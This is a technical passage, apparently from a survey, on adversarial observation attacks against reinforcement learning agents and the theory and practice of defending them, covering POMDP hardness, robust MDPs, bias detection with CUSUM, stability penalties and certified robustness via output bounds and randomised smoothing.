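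The critic also allows for every action that a perturbation within ε could cause, regardless of the previous perturbation, so it does not apply the limit on the rate of change.

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on four tasks in which a simulated ball or car moves in a circle or runs between boundaries. Their temporally coupled attacker, Worst-TC, picks the action with the lowest estimated reward minus a weighted safety cost. It does this one step at a time with the victim's undisturbed estimates, so it doesn't plan. They also tested random noise, MAD, and MC, a one-step attack that maximises the estimated safety cost. The table compares TCRL with an agent trained against MC:

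| Task | MC-trained, cost under Worst-TC | TCRL, cost under Worst-TC | MC-trained, highest cost in any test | TCRL, highest cost in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 25.32 | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 29.32 | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 2.80 | 2.38 | 5.38 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL had the lower cost under Worst-TC in all four tasks. But MC, an attack with no limit on its rate of change, caused TCRL about three to four times as much cost as Worst-TC did in every task. TCRL was safer with the ball but less safe with the car, judged by the highest cost in any test.

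Worst-TC also seems to have been a weak attack on TCRL if the goal was to lower reward, because the agent earned more under Worst-TC than with no attack in all four tasks. When the car ran between boundaries, for instance, it earned 900 instead of 760. Xu and colleagues explain that TCRL makes the agent cautious, which lowers its reward in normal conditions but helps it under attack.

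## Why the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's

A type of attack can be harder to defend against in three senses. It may lower the guaranteed return, which is the return the best defence secures against the worst attack of that type. It may also make the best defence harder to find, or make it harder to check that a given defence works.

The junction example illustrates the first meaning. Suppose a designer can prevent only one of the robot's three possible mistakes. The robot starts at J, and an attacker that sees nothing to gain does not interfere.

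| Mistake ruled out | Return under MinQ | Return under the best planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10 | −8 |
| Turn | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 0 | 0 |

Ruling out stalling is the designer's best choice against MinQ, where it guarantees 10, but the worst of the three choices against a planner, where the best available guarantee is 0. The best guarantee against a planner can never be higher than the best guarantee against a one-step adversary, because a planner can always copy a one-step attack.

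The other two meanings need a longer argument. It starts from the victim's inability to see the true state, then covers the kind of policy this requires and how much computation it takes to find one.

### The victim cannot see the true state

An attacker facing a fixed victim solves an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the reverse problem is of a different kind. A victim facing a fixed attacker has to solve a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s) and never sees the state s itself. In this case the attacker sets those probabilities:

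O(ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s)

In a POMDP, the same observation can come from several states, and earlier observations and actions help to tell them apart. The best policy therefore works from a belief b, which gives the probability of each state. After action a and a new observation ŝ′, the belief becomes

b′(s′) ∝ ν(ŝ′ | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is the probability that the action led to a given state, and the first factor is the probability that the attacker would show ŝ′ in that state. In a world of 100 states, the attacker has to choose a perturbation for each state, while the victim has to choose an action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs about which state it is in.

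However, this result applies to any fixed attacker whose choice depends only on the state, including MinQ and MAD. The difficulty comes from false observations, not from planning. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a fixed attacker acts on the environment but not the observations, the victim still has an ordinary MDP. A planning attacker that acts only on the environment can therefore give the victim an easier problem than a one-step attacker that falsifies observations.

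The attacker's advantage also depends on seeing the true state. An attacker that could read only a noisy sensor would, like the defender, have to rely on beliefs about the state.

### No policy need be best from every start

Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and two actions to show how false observations affect the defender. The attacker may show the defender any of the three states at any time, and the defender doesn't see its rewards. The discount factor is 0.99.

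| State | Action A1 | Action A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | reward 0, stay | reward 1, move to S2 |
| S2 | reward 1, stay | reward 0, move to S3 |
| S3 | reward 1, stay | reward 0, move to S1 |

(The list of transitions printed in the paper conflicts with its own rewards and values. This table follows the rewards and values.)

Without an attacker, the victim should play A2 in S1 and A1 elsewhere. It then earns 1 on every step, for a return of 100. An attacker can reduce this to 0 by showing S2 when the victim is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so that the victim always takes the wrong action.

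In each state, the wrong action has an undisturbed value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, against 100 for the right one, so MinQ finds the same attack as a planning adversary. The defender still has a problem here, even though the planning gap is zero.

A victim that knew about this attack could decode it, playing A2 when shown S2 and A1 when shown S1, and would earn 100 again. But the attacker could respond by showing the victim the true state in S1. The victim would then stay there forever and earn nothing. The defender therefore needs a policy that still does well after the attacker adapts to it.

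This table lists what several policies earn under the strongest attack on each. Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last two follow from the same rules.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| A1 or A2 with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9, otherwise A2 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
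| A2 once, then always A1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Every policy except the first ignores what the attacker shows, so the attacker can't affect it.

The table shows why a defender may need randomness. Of the eight deterministic policies without memory, six choose different actions for different observations, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action, and the defender earns 0 from every starting state. The other two, "always A1" and "always A2", each earn less than 50 from at least one of the three states, while tossing a coin between A1 and A2 earns at least 50 from all of them. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

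It also shows that no memoryless policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the victim must play A1 whatever it observes. It then earns 0 from S1, where choosing by coin toss would earn 50. If the victim starts in S1, the best any memoryless policy can guarantee is about 61. The attacker can show the same observation in every state, so the victim might as well play A1 with a fixed probability, and the best probability is about 90%.

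Memory changes this if the victim knows where it starts. From S1 it can play A2 once and A1 from then on, which earns the full 100 under any attack. It only has to remember that it has already moved. But the same plan would take a victim starting in S3 to S1, where it would stay and earn nothing.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that no policy with memory is best from every start in this example either. Such a policy would have to earn some reward from S1 even when the attacker reports the true state. So at some point, after seeing S1 several times in a row and playing A1 each time, it must play A2 with some probability. An attacker can produce the same history when the victim is really in S3 by reporting S1 every time. The victim then sometimes plays A2 in S3, which brings its return from there below 100.

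Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for a given distribution of starting states, from a uniformly optimal one, which is best for all of them. The example rules out only a uniformly optimal policy. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with memory always exists in a finite problem when the starting distribution is fixed. Many designers know where their agent's episodes begin. The lack of a uniformly optimal policy also doesn't by itself mean a low return.

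### What memory is worth

Memory helps because a false observation has to fit with everything else the victim knows. For example, suppose an agent is walking along a row of numbered squares, and an attacker can shift its apparent position by at most one. The agent sees 3, so it must be at 2, 3 or 4. After it steps right, it must be at 3, 4 or 5. It now sees 5, which is possible only from 4, 5 or 6, so it must be at 4 or 5. If it steps right again and sees 7, it must be at 6. An agent without memory that sees 7 could be at 6, 7 or 8.

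Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2021 on the small grid where their trained attacker had repeatedly driven an agent into a trap. They kept the attacker fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to the solver SARSOP, which produced a controller with eight internal states. The controller's current internal state determines its action, and each observation can move it to another state. This small memory nearly eliminated the effect of the attack, and the agent's reward was close to perfect.

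The controller was designed to counter one attack. A tester would have to let the attacker adapt to the controller to find out what it guarantees. The attacker's problem would still be an ordinary MDP, with up to eight times as many states.

Kaplowitz and colleagues let both the attacker and the victim adapt and gave both a memory. Their test used 12 decisions in the Atari game Freeway, each lasting 30 frames. With the standard start, the victim could play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions, so no false observation could hurt it. To make the problem harder, they started the game in one of two similar situations with equal probability and let the attacker disguise one as the other.

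The victim's value was 0.857 without an attack. Under attack, it fell to about 0.759 when neither side had a memory and to 0.817 when both did, so giving both sides a memory removed nearly three fifths of the loss.

Giving both sides a memory can also hurt the victim. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the victim's value is 0.25 if neither side has a memory and 0 if both do. The attacker uses its memory to choose a different pattern of false reports after each possible first move, and the victim's own memory doesn't make up for that.

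### The cost of finding the best defence

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares how much computation each side needs. The attacker can alter any combination of states, observations, actions and rewards. The paper splits each time step into four smaller ones, one for each kind of change, and shows that the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP. In a finite problem with a memoryless victim, the attacker can find its best attack in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

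The defender's problem is NP-hard if the attacker can alter observations, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. It remains NP-hard even if a near-optimal defence is enough and both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. The proof relies on the hardness of POMDPs, since finding a near-optimal memoryless response to a single fixed attack is already NP-hard, even when that attack involves no planning.

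McMahan and colleagues also identify cases in which the defender's problem is easy. Suppose the victim sees the true state and the attacker can only replace its action a with another action a† from a permitted set B(s, a). The two sides then take turns in full view of each other. With h steps left, the victim's guaranteed value is

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ min over a† in B(s, a) of [R(s, a†) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a†) Vₕ₋₁(s′)]

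The defender works backwards from the last step. For each possible action, it finds the attacker's most harmful reply, then picks the action whose worst reply does the least damage. It doesn't need to randomize, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replying. The computation takes polynomial time even though the attacker plans over the whole episode, so planning alone doesn't make a defence hard to compute.

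A ten-by-ten grid illustrates this. An agent has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored areas. The agent's usual route earns 3 without an attack, −100 if the attacker falsifies observations in those areas, 0 if the attacker moves the agent, and −160 if the attacker replaces its actions. The defended agent takes a path between the two areas and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. It gives up no reward because, in this grid, a safe route happened to be just as short as the unsafe one.

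NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute defences with memory by narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the victim's value. On random games with four actions per step, this took about 1.5 seconds for six steps, 52 seconds for eight and 2,200 seconds for ten. The Freeway problem took only 2 seconds for 12 steps, because many different histories lead to equivalent situations. Episodes in the robot and Atari experiments last for hundreds or thousands of steps, which is far too long for an exact method whose running time grows this quickly.

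Memory also makes a victim's defence harder to check. McMahan and colleagues extend their attack to victims with memory, but the attacker's MDP then grows with the table that lists the victim's response to every possible history. If the memory is unrestricted, that table grows exponentially with history length. A compact memory, like the eight-state controller, avoids this exponential growth.

### Limits that link one state to another

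A related question arises in robust MDPs, where the agent sees the true state but doesn't know the exact transition probabilities, so it assumes the worst within some set of possible probabilities. The set is rectangular if the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. Grand-Clément explains that designers can then adapt the methods used for ordinary MDPs. If the possibilities in different states are linked, the set is coupled, or non-rectangular.

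Suppose a courier crosses two rivers every day. At each river, the courier earns 1 for choosing the bridge if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while the ferry always earns 0.6. An attacker chooses which bridges to close before the first day and can't change this choice later.

- If the attacker may close either bridge or both, the set is rectangular. The courier should take both ferries, which guarantees 1.2 a day.
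- If the attacker may close at most one bridge, the set is coupled. A courier without memory still can't guarantee more than 1.2. One with memory can try both bridges on the first day and then avoid the closed one, which guarantees 1.6 a day from then on.

Coupling weakens the attacker and can raise the guaranteed return, which would make the defender's problem easier in the first sense. But it can also make a defence harder to check, which is the third sense. In a rectangular set, a tester can look for the worst case one state at a time. With 30 bridges and complicated rules about which can be closed together, the tester may have to consider up to a billion combinations.

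A cap on the number of strikes links the attacker's choices in different states more weakly, because an attacker that decides as it goes only has to count the strikes it has left. Counting is not enough for an attacker that commits to everything in advance, because what it may do in one state can depend on its choices in all the others.

Earlier work showed that evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general coupled sets. The proof encodes a hard problem in a set with many flat faces, one for each of the problem's constraints. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this proof doesn't apply to sets defined by a single limit on the total deviation, such as a ball. The paper describes a ball as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, each of which is easy to evaluate, and uses this to derive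 a method for finding the worst case.

They also argue that rectangular sets are too pessimistic, because most of their volume lies near the corners, where everything goes wrong at once. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only about 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, generalise the courier's strategy. They measure long-run average reward and assume that the attacker picks one set of transition probabilities and never changes it. They prove that a policy is robustly optimal if it learns fast enough that its average loss per step, compared with an agent that knew those probabilities, shrinks to zero whatever the attacker picked.

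Such learning policies exist if the best long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, which is the case when no early mistake can trap the agent for good. A robot that can fall off a ledge doesn't meet this condition. The result also doesn't cover an attacker that revises its choices while the victim learns.

### Might the ordinary policy already be robust?

The case for a harder defence assumes that an attacker can make the wrong action look best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that small perturbations rarely can. Write Q* for the action values of the best policy without an attacker. Their consistency assumption is that every observation within ε of a state s has the same best action as s:

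argmaxₐ Q*(s′, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) whenever ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε

If this assumption holds everywhere, the ordinary best policy takes the right action under any permitted attack. The policy needs no randomness or memory, it is best from every starting state, and an attacker gains nothing by planning. The three-state example violates the assumption because the attacker can make S1 look like S2, where a different action is best.

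Li and colleagues prove that, apart from a set of zero volume, every exception lies within ε of a state where two actions are tied for best or where Q* jumps. They estimate that the affected region shrinks like εᵈ when a state has d components, and so is tiny in complicated tasks.

That estimate seems too optimistic. It holds for isolated points, but the boundary between a region where the agent should turn left and one where it should turn right is usually a line or a surface, and the strip around it shrinks only in proportion to ε.

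The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Suppose one can get from any state to any other through a chain of states, each within ε of the last. Under the assumption, neighbours in the chain must share a best action, so the same action must be best everywhere. In a task where the best action varies, the assumption can therefore hold only if gaps wider than ε separate states with different best actions. This is plausible for Atari images with very small budgets, but much less plausible for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously.

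Ties matter less when values change smoothly. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack within ε can lower the value of the chosen action by at most 2Lε at each step. The total loss is then at most 2Lε / (1 − γ), even if the attacker plans ahead. Ties can still cause serious losses where values change abruptly, such as at the edge of a drop or just before a collision.

In the junction example, a planner uses the harmless tie between staying and turning at J to bring the robot to the ledge. So even if exceptions are rare, a planner may need only a few of them.

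*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may now show the agent only observations that share the true state's best action. This makes the theorem cleaner, but a real attacker has no reason to respect the restriction. The paper also extends the experiments to simulated robots with continuous actions, although the theory still assumes a finite number of actions. If the best motor force changes slightly with every joint angle, almost any perturbation changes the best action, though often with little effect on reward.

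Li and colleagues argue that trained agents are fragile, even if the ordinary best policy is robust, because of how training measures error. A network's estimate of Q* can be very accurate on average but badly wrong in narrow spikes. These spikes may cover almost none of the state space, yet be spread so evenly that every state has one within ε. The agent then does well until an attacker moves its observations onto the spikes. In their example, keeping the largest error small, instead of the average error, confines the vulnerable states to a narrow strip.

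They built a training method on this idea and tested it on four Atari games. The agents earned nearly the same rewards with and without an attack, but the attack was PGD with ten gradient steps, which doesn't plan.

Conventional training and training against attacks have the same best policy in theory, but they produced different policies on simulated robots. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that a conventionally trained agent controlling the four-legged Ant robot had a return of 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the most damaging of six attacks. An agent trained against the strongest attacks it could find had a return of 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under the most damaging one. Across four robots, this kind of training reduced the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. The paper attributes the difference to where training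 gets stuck on the way to the best policy, which for training against strong attackers tends to be at cautious policies with low returns.

### Detecting a small, steady bias

A victim with memory can also notice that something is wrong. Suppose a sensor's errors average zero without an attack, and an alarm goes off when a single error is more than 3 standard deviations above zero. Each reading then has a 0.13% chance of a false alarm. If an attacker adds 0.2 standard deviations to every reading, the chance of an alarm rises to only 0.26%, so the victim can hardly detect the attack from one reading at a time.

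A bias of 0.2 per reading accumulates, while random errors partly cancel. Over 400 readings, the bias adds up to 400 × 0.2 = 80. The sum of 400 independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The expected total is therefore 4 standard deviations above normal, and an alarm set at 3 standard deviations would catch it about 84% of the time. A bias half as large would need four times as many readings to stand out as clearly.

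A fixed window of 400 readings works best if the attack begins when the window does. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, doesn't need to know the starting time. It keeps one running number C, which begins at zero and changes with each error x:

C ← max(0, C + x − k)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h. Designers usually set k to half the bias they want to detect, so k is 0.1 here. Without an attack, C tends to drift down by 0.1 per reading and keeps returning to zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later attack. With the bias, C drifts up by 0.1 per reading until it crosses the threshold.

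Standard approximations give the following averages:

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Single error above 3 | 741 | 391 |
| CUSUM with h = 13.5 | about 740 | about 100 |
| CUSUM with h = 24 | about 7,400 | about 200 |

CUSUM detects the bias about four times as fast at the same false-alarm rate. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 100 readings to the detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold h, while the delay grows roughly linearly.

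Wang and Si use a related test to decide when a victim should change its policy. Their agent starts with the best policy for the worst case it expects and keeps checking whether the transitions it sees fit that case. If the test rejects the worst case, the agent switches to learning for the rest of that stage. Later stages are longer and have fewer false alarms, and the expected delay before a correct rejection grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. The agent's total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below what the guaranteed average would give, while the shortfall of a policy that explores all the time keeps growing.

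These calculations assume that the designer knows what normal readings look like, and the CUSUM figures also assume that successive errors are independent. If a sensor that reads high at one moment tends to read high at the next, random errors cancel less, so the designer has to raise the threshold and detection takes longer. Even in the ideal case, the victim acts on biased observations for about 100 steps before the alarm, so its policy still has to limit the damage until then.

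## Defences that keep each decision stable

A defender can make each of the victim's decisions harder to change, rather than trying to anticipate the attacker's plan. If no permitted perturbation can change an action much, a plan built from such perturbations can have little effect.

Suppose training has made the robot in the junction example so stable that a perturbation can raise the probability of a wrong action by at most 1 percentage point. An attacker that always tries to stall the robot lowers its return from 10 to 9.9. An attacker that tries to turn the robot and then make it fall lowers the return only to 9.98, because that plan needs two unlikely mistakes. The best planned attack is now to stall the robot, as MinQ does, so the planning gap is zero. The gap stays at zero until the attacker can raise the probability of a wrong action by about 6 percentage points.

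### From a small shift to a bounded loss

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues, from which they derived their MAD attack, gives a general guarantee of this kind. They measure a change in behaviour by the total variation distance D, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a car turns left 90% of the time and a perturbation reduces this to 70%, D is 0.2. For every starting state s,

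V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × (largest D that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state)

α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

Ṽ is the value under the strongest attack, so the guarantee holds even against attackers that plan ahead. This is the best argument for defending one step at a time.

However, α grows quickly with the horizon. It is 182 times the largest reward for γ = 0.9 and 19,802 times for γ = 0.99. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, every return lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so no attack can reduce the return by more than 20R for γ = 0.9 or 200R for γ = 0.99. The theorem's bound is therefore no tighter than these limits once an attacker can shift the action distribution by about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 or 0.010 for γ = 0.99.

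The printed constant is also slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the proof omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one term. The corrected constant is

α = 2R/(1−γ)²

which gives 200R and 20,000R. The bound then becomes empty at shifts of exactly 0.1 and 0.01, or 1−γ in general.

A short argument leads to the same constant. Suppose an attacked victim and an undisturbed one start in the same state. At each step, the probability that their actions differ for the first time is at most p, the largest shift. If they first differ at step t, the attacked victim loses at most γᵗ × 2R/(1−γ), even if everything goes wrong from then on. Multiplying this by p and summing over all steps bounds the expected loss by 2Rp/(1−γ)². The bound also holds for an attacker that plans, because planning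 can only affect what happens after the actions first differ, and the bound already uses the worst case for that period.

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), so the bound grows with the horizon squared, as Ross and colleagues found for accidental errors in imitation learning. One can tighten it a little, since the first difference can occur only once:

loss ≤ 2Rp / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γp)]

At p = 1−γ, this bound allows a loss of about half the possible range of returns, while the simpler bound rules nothing out. No general bound in terms of p, γ and R can be tighter, because an attacker can reach this one in a task that gives a reward of R on every step until the first wrong action and −R from then on. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, the attacker lowers the victim's return by 0.198R, which is exactly the bound and more than the 0.182R that the uncorrected theorem allows.

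In most tasks, the loss is smaller than the bound. In the junction example the largest absolute reward is 10, so a 1% shift gives a corrected bound of 200 × 10 × 0.01 = 20. The robot actually loses 0.1 under that shift, and even an unlimited attack makes it lose only 18.

Andam and colleagues also replace the largest shift in any state with the average shift across the states that the undisturbed victim visits. This helps if the victim never reaches the vulnerable states. For instance, if no perturbation can change the robot's action at J, it doesn't matter how easily an attacker could make it fall at K.

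### Training for stability

The theorem suggests adding a penalty to the training objective for large changes in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did this for several training algorithms. Their SA-PPO applies to policies that output a mean action with some random spread. For each state in a batch, it penalises the largest change in the mean action that a permitted perturbation can cause, measured as in MAD.

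For a deep Q-network, D is either 0 or 1, which gives training no gradual signal. SA-DQN instead penalises each state by

max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where a* is the best action on the true observation, ŝ is a permitted false one, and c is a small margin. If some perturbation puts another action ahead by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. Once a* leads by at least c on every permitted observation, the penalty can't fall any further, so training has no reason to widen the lead.

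Simply training on attacked observations worked much worse. A PPO agent trained on Hopper with half of its training steps attacked had a return of 174 when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. A Pong agent trained in a similar way still lost every point under attack.

SA-PPO improved robustness to one-step attacks on all three robots in the main test. On Humanoid, which has 376 numbers in each observation, the strongest attack tested cut an ordinary agent's return from 5,271 to 884 and one SA-PPO agent's return from 6,624 to 6,074. On Walker2d, the strongest attack left an ordinary agent with a return of 914 and an SA-PPO agent with 2,468. Learned attackers have since done more damage to SA-PPO agents.

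### Bounding what the network can output

Both penalties require the worst permitted observation, which is hard to find. A gradient search may miss it, which makes the penalty too small. The alternative is to compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce for observations within the budget.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. If one input lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and another between 0.3 and 0.5, their difference lies between 0 and 0.4, and the next layer starts from that range. The computed range always contains the true value but can be much too wide. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

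Zhang and colleagues combined this method with a tighter one, and the combination takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Because the computed range overestimates the possible change, training that shrinks the range also limits the true worst case.

The ranges can also certify individual decisions. If the lowest possible rating of a* is above the highest possible rating of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the decision. This table shows results for SA-DQN agents trained with output bounds. The attack was PGD with ten gradient steps, and the budget was 1/255 per pixel, one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

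| Game | No attack | Under PGD | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Under the same attack, ordinary agents scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 56 in BankHeist. SA-DQN agents trained with a gradient search instead of output bounds had no certified actions in any game, although the Pong agent still scored 21 under attack.

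In Pong and Freeway, no attack within the budget could have changed the tested episodes, however well the attacker planned. This guarantee may not hold for games with other random starts. It also fails when some actions lack a certificate, and the number of branches to check then grows quickly. In a BankHeist episode of 1,000 decisions, an uncertified rate of 1.6% would leave 16 decisions uncertified. With two possible actions at each, a tester would have to follow up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 branches to find the lowest return, and more if those branches led to further uncertified decisions. For RoadRunner, the same calculation gives 2⁵²⁵ branches. RoadRunner's score didn't change under PGD, but PGD doesn't plan, so a planned attack might still lower it.

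Output bounds limit how far a continuous action can move, but deriving a limit on lost reward from them requires knowledge of the environment. A slightly weaker push from a robot's leg may not reduce the reward, or it may make the robot fall.

RADIAL-RL, a defence from 2021, uses output bounds to take account of which changes do harm. As Andam and colleagues describe the version for PPO, it starts from the advantage of each action,

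A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is positive for actions that are better than the policy's average. It then computes the training loss as if an attacker had given every better action its lowest possible probability and every worse action its highest. A single false observation may not be able to do all of this at once, so the resulting loss is pessimistic.

### Certificates for a whole episode

Some certificates allow individual actions to change. Most of these rely on randomised smoothing, which was developed for classifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input and uses the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the frequency of each answer can't change much.

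Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this idea to Q-values. The agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. To compute the certified radius, they rescale the averages so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the best action then has a value of q₁ and the runner-up q₂, no perturbation shorter than

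r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.29σ. With q₂ = 0.79, it shrinks to 0.018σ. More noise increases σ but also tends to bring the two averages together, so the best amount depends on the task. The averages come from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

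The radius is a Euclidean length, so it is hard to compare with a limit on each pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 84/255, or about 0.33. A radius of 0.29σ would cover that perturbation only if the noise had a standard deviation σ of about 1.1, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods and found that the certified radius in Pong rises and falls periodically during play. RADIAL-RL had the strongest certificates in Freeway.

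They also certify a lower limit on the return when the attacker may use a perturbation of length ε at every step. One of their methods smooths a function that maps the list of perturbations for the whole episode to the return. A fixed list describes only an attacker that commits to its perturbations in advance, not one that chooses them while watching the victim.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains the problem with a two-step example. The agent adds noise to its first observation and acts on the result. Its action reveals information about the noise, which the attacker can use when choosing the second perturbation. The joint distribution of the two attacked observations is then no longer the original Gaussian with a shifted mean, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

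The paper repairs the proof for an attacker with a total budget B, where B² is the sum of the squared lengths of all perturbations in the episode:

1. Replace an attacker that makes random choices with one that always makes its most harmful choice. This can't weaken the attack.
2. Let it spend whatever budget remains on the last step.
3. Fix everything that happened before the last two perturbations. The remaining noise is Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations. Move the whole of that length into the earlier one.
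4. Repeat until the entire budget is in the first perturbation.

At the first step there is no earlier noise to react to, so the classifier argument works again. If the smoothed agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This means that in the worst possible game, a planner can't do more damage than an attacker that spends its whole budget at once, though planning may still help in a particular game. The paper constructs such a worst-case game, with a single decision, to show that nobody can improve the certificate without assumptions about the task.

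An attacker that may use a perturbation of fixed length at every step has a total budget that grows with the square root of the episode's length. Suppose each perturbation has length 0.1σ and the agent wins 99% of its games without an attack:

| Steps | B/σ | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91% |
| 400 | 2 | 63% |
| 900 | 3 | 25% |

This decline is much slower than in Theorem 5, but it still favours short episodes. The main Pong test ended after one point, or about 100 steps, and the Freeway test after 250 steps. The paper reports that in full games of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

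The smoothed agents withstood attacks much better than their certificates guaranteed. But the attack used undisturbed Q-values to choose when and how to perturb, so a planning adversary might have brought their performance closer to the guaranteed minimum.

### What stability costs

A perfectly stable agent would ignore its observations, so increasing stability should eventually reduce reward. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* measures the returns of several defences when there is no attack. These include worst-case training, which trains the agent against the strongest attacks it can find, and BAR-PPO, the paper's own method.

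| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | RADIAL | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,518 | 3,254 | 3,684 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,875 | 2,531 | 4,732 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,780 | 4,739 | 4,837 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,367 | 4,358 | 5,024 |

Compared with ordinary training, SA-PPO never lost more than about 5% in performance, and it did better on two robots. RADIAL lost 46% on Walker2d and 19% on Ant, and worst-case training lost by far the most.

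According to the paper, worst-case training gets stuck at cautious policies because any policy that is still vulnerable has a very low return under a strong attacker. Training then avoids that policy, even if it is a step towards a better one. In a small example with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor but robust policy from about a third of starting policies.

BAR-PPO trains the agent against an attacker weaker than the worst case, one that looks for the largest change in the agent's behaviour and ignores reward, as MAD does. SA-PPO penalises that change directly, while BAR-PPO also trains the agent to earn reward in spite of it. When no ordinary training was mixed in, using the weaker attacker raised returns without an attack by 75% to 156% compared with worst-case training. It also raised the lowest return under six attacks, two of them learned planners, by 4% on Hopper,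 61% on Ant, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on HalfCheetah.

Training against an attacker that doesn't plan gave better protection against planners than training against the strongest attacks available. The full BAR-PPO method also had a higher worst return than SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR-PPO on all four robots, beating the next best by 4% to 154%. But the most damaging attack still reduced the return of BAR-PPO agents by 34% to 64%.

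### Combining penalties and setting a limit

Andam and colleagues explain why two kinds of penalty can work better together than separately. They prove that

lost return ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ) + α′ × E[D(s)]

Here s is a state that the undisturbed victim visits, a is an action it takes under attack, D(s) is the shift in its action distribution, and α′ is 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest absolute advantage. RADIAL reduces the term with A, which adds up the loss from each wrong action as if the victim then continued undisturbed. The smoothness penalty reduces the term with D, which accounts for the attack leading the victim to states it wouldn't normally visit.

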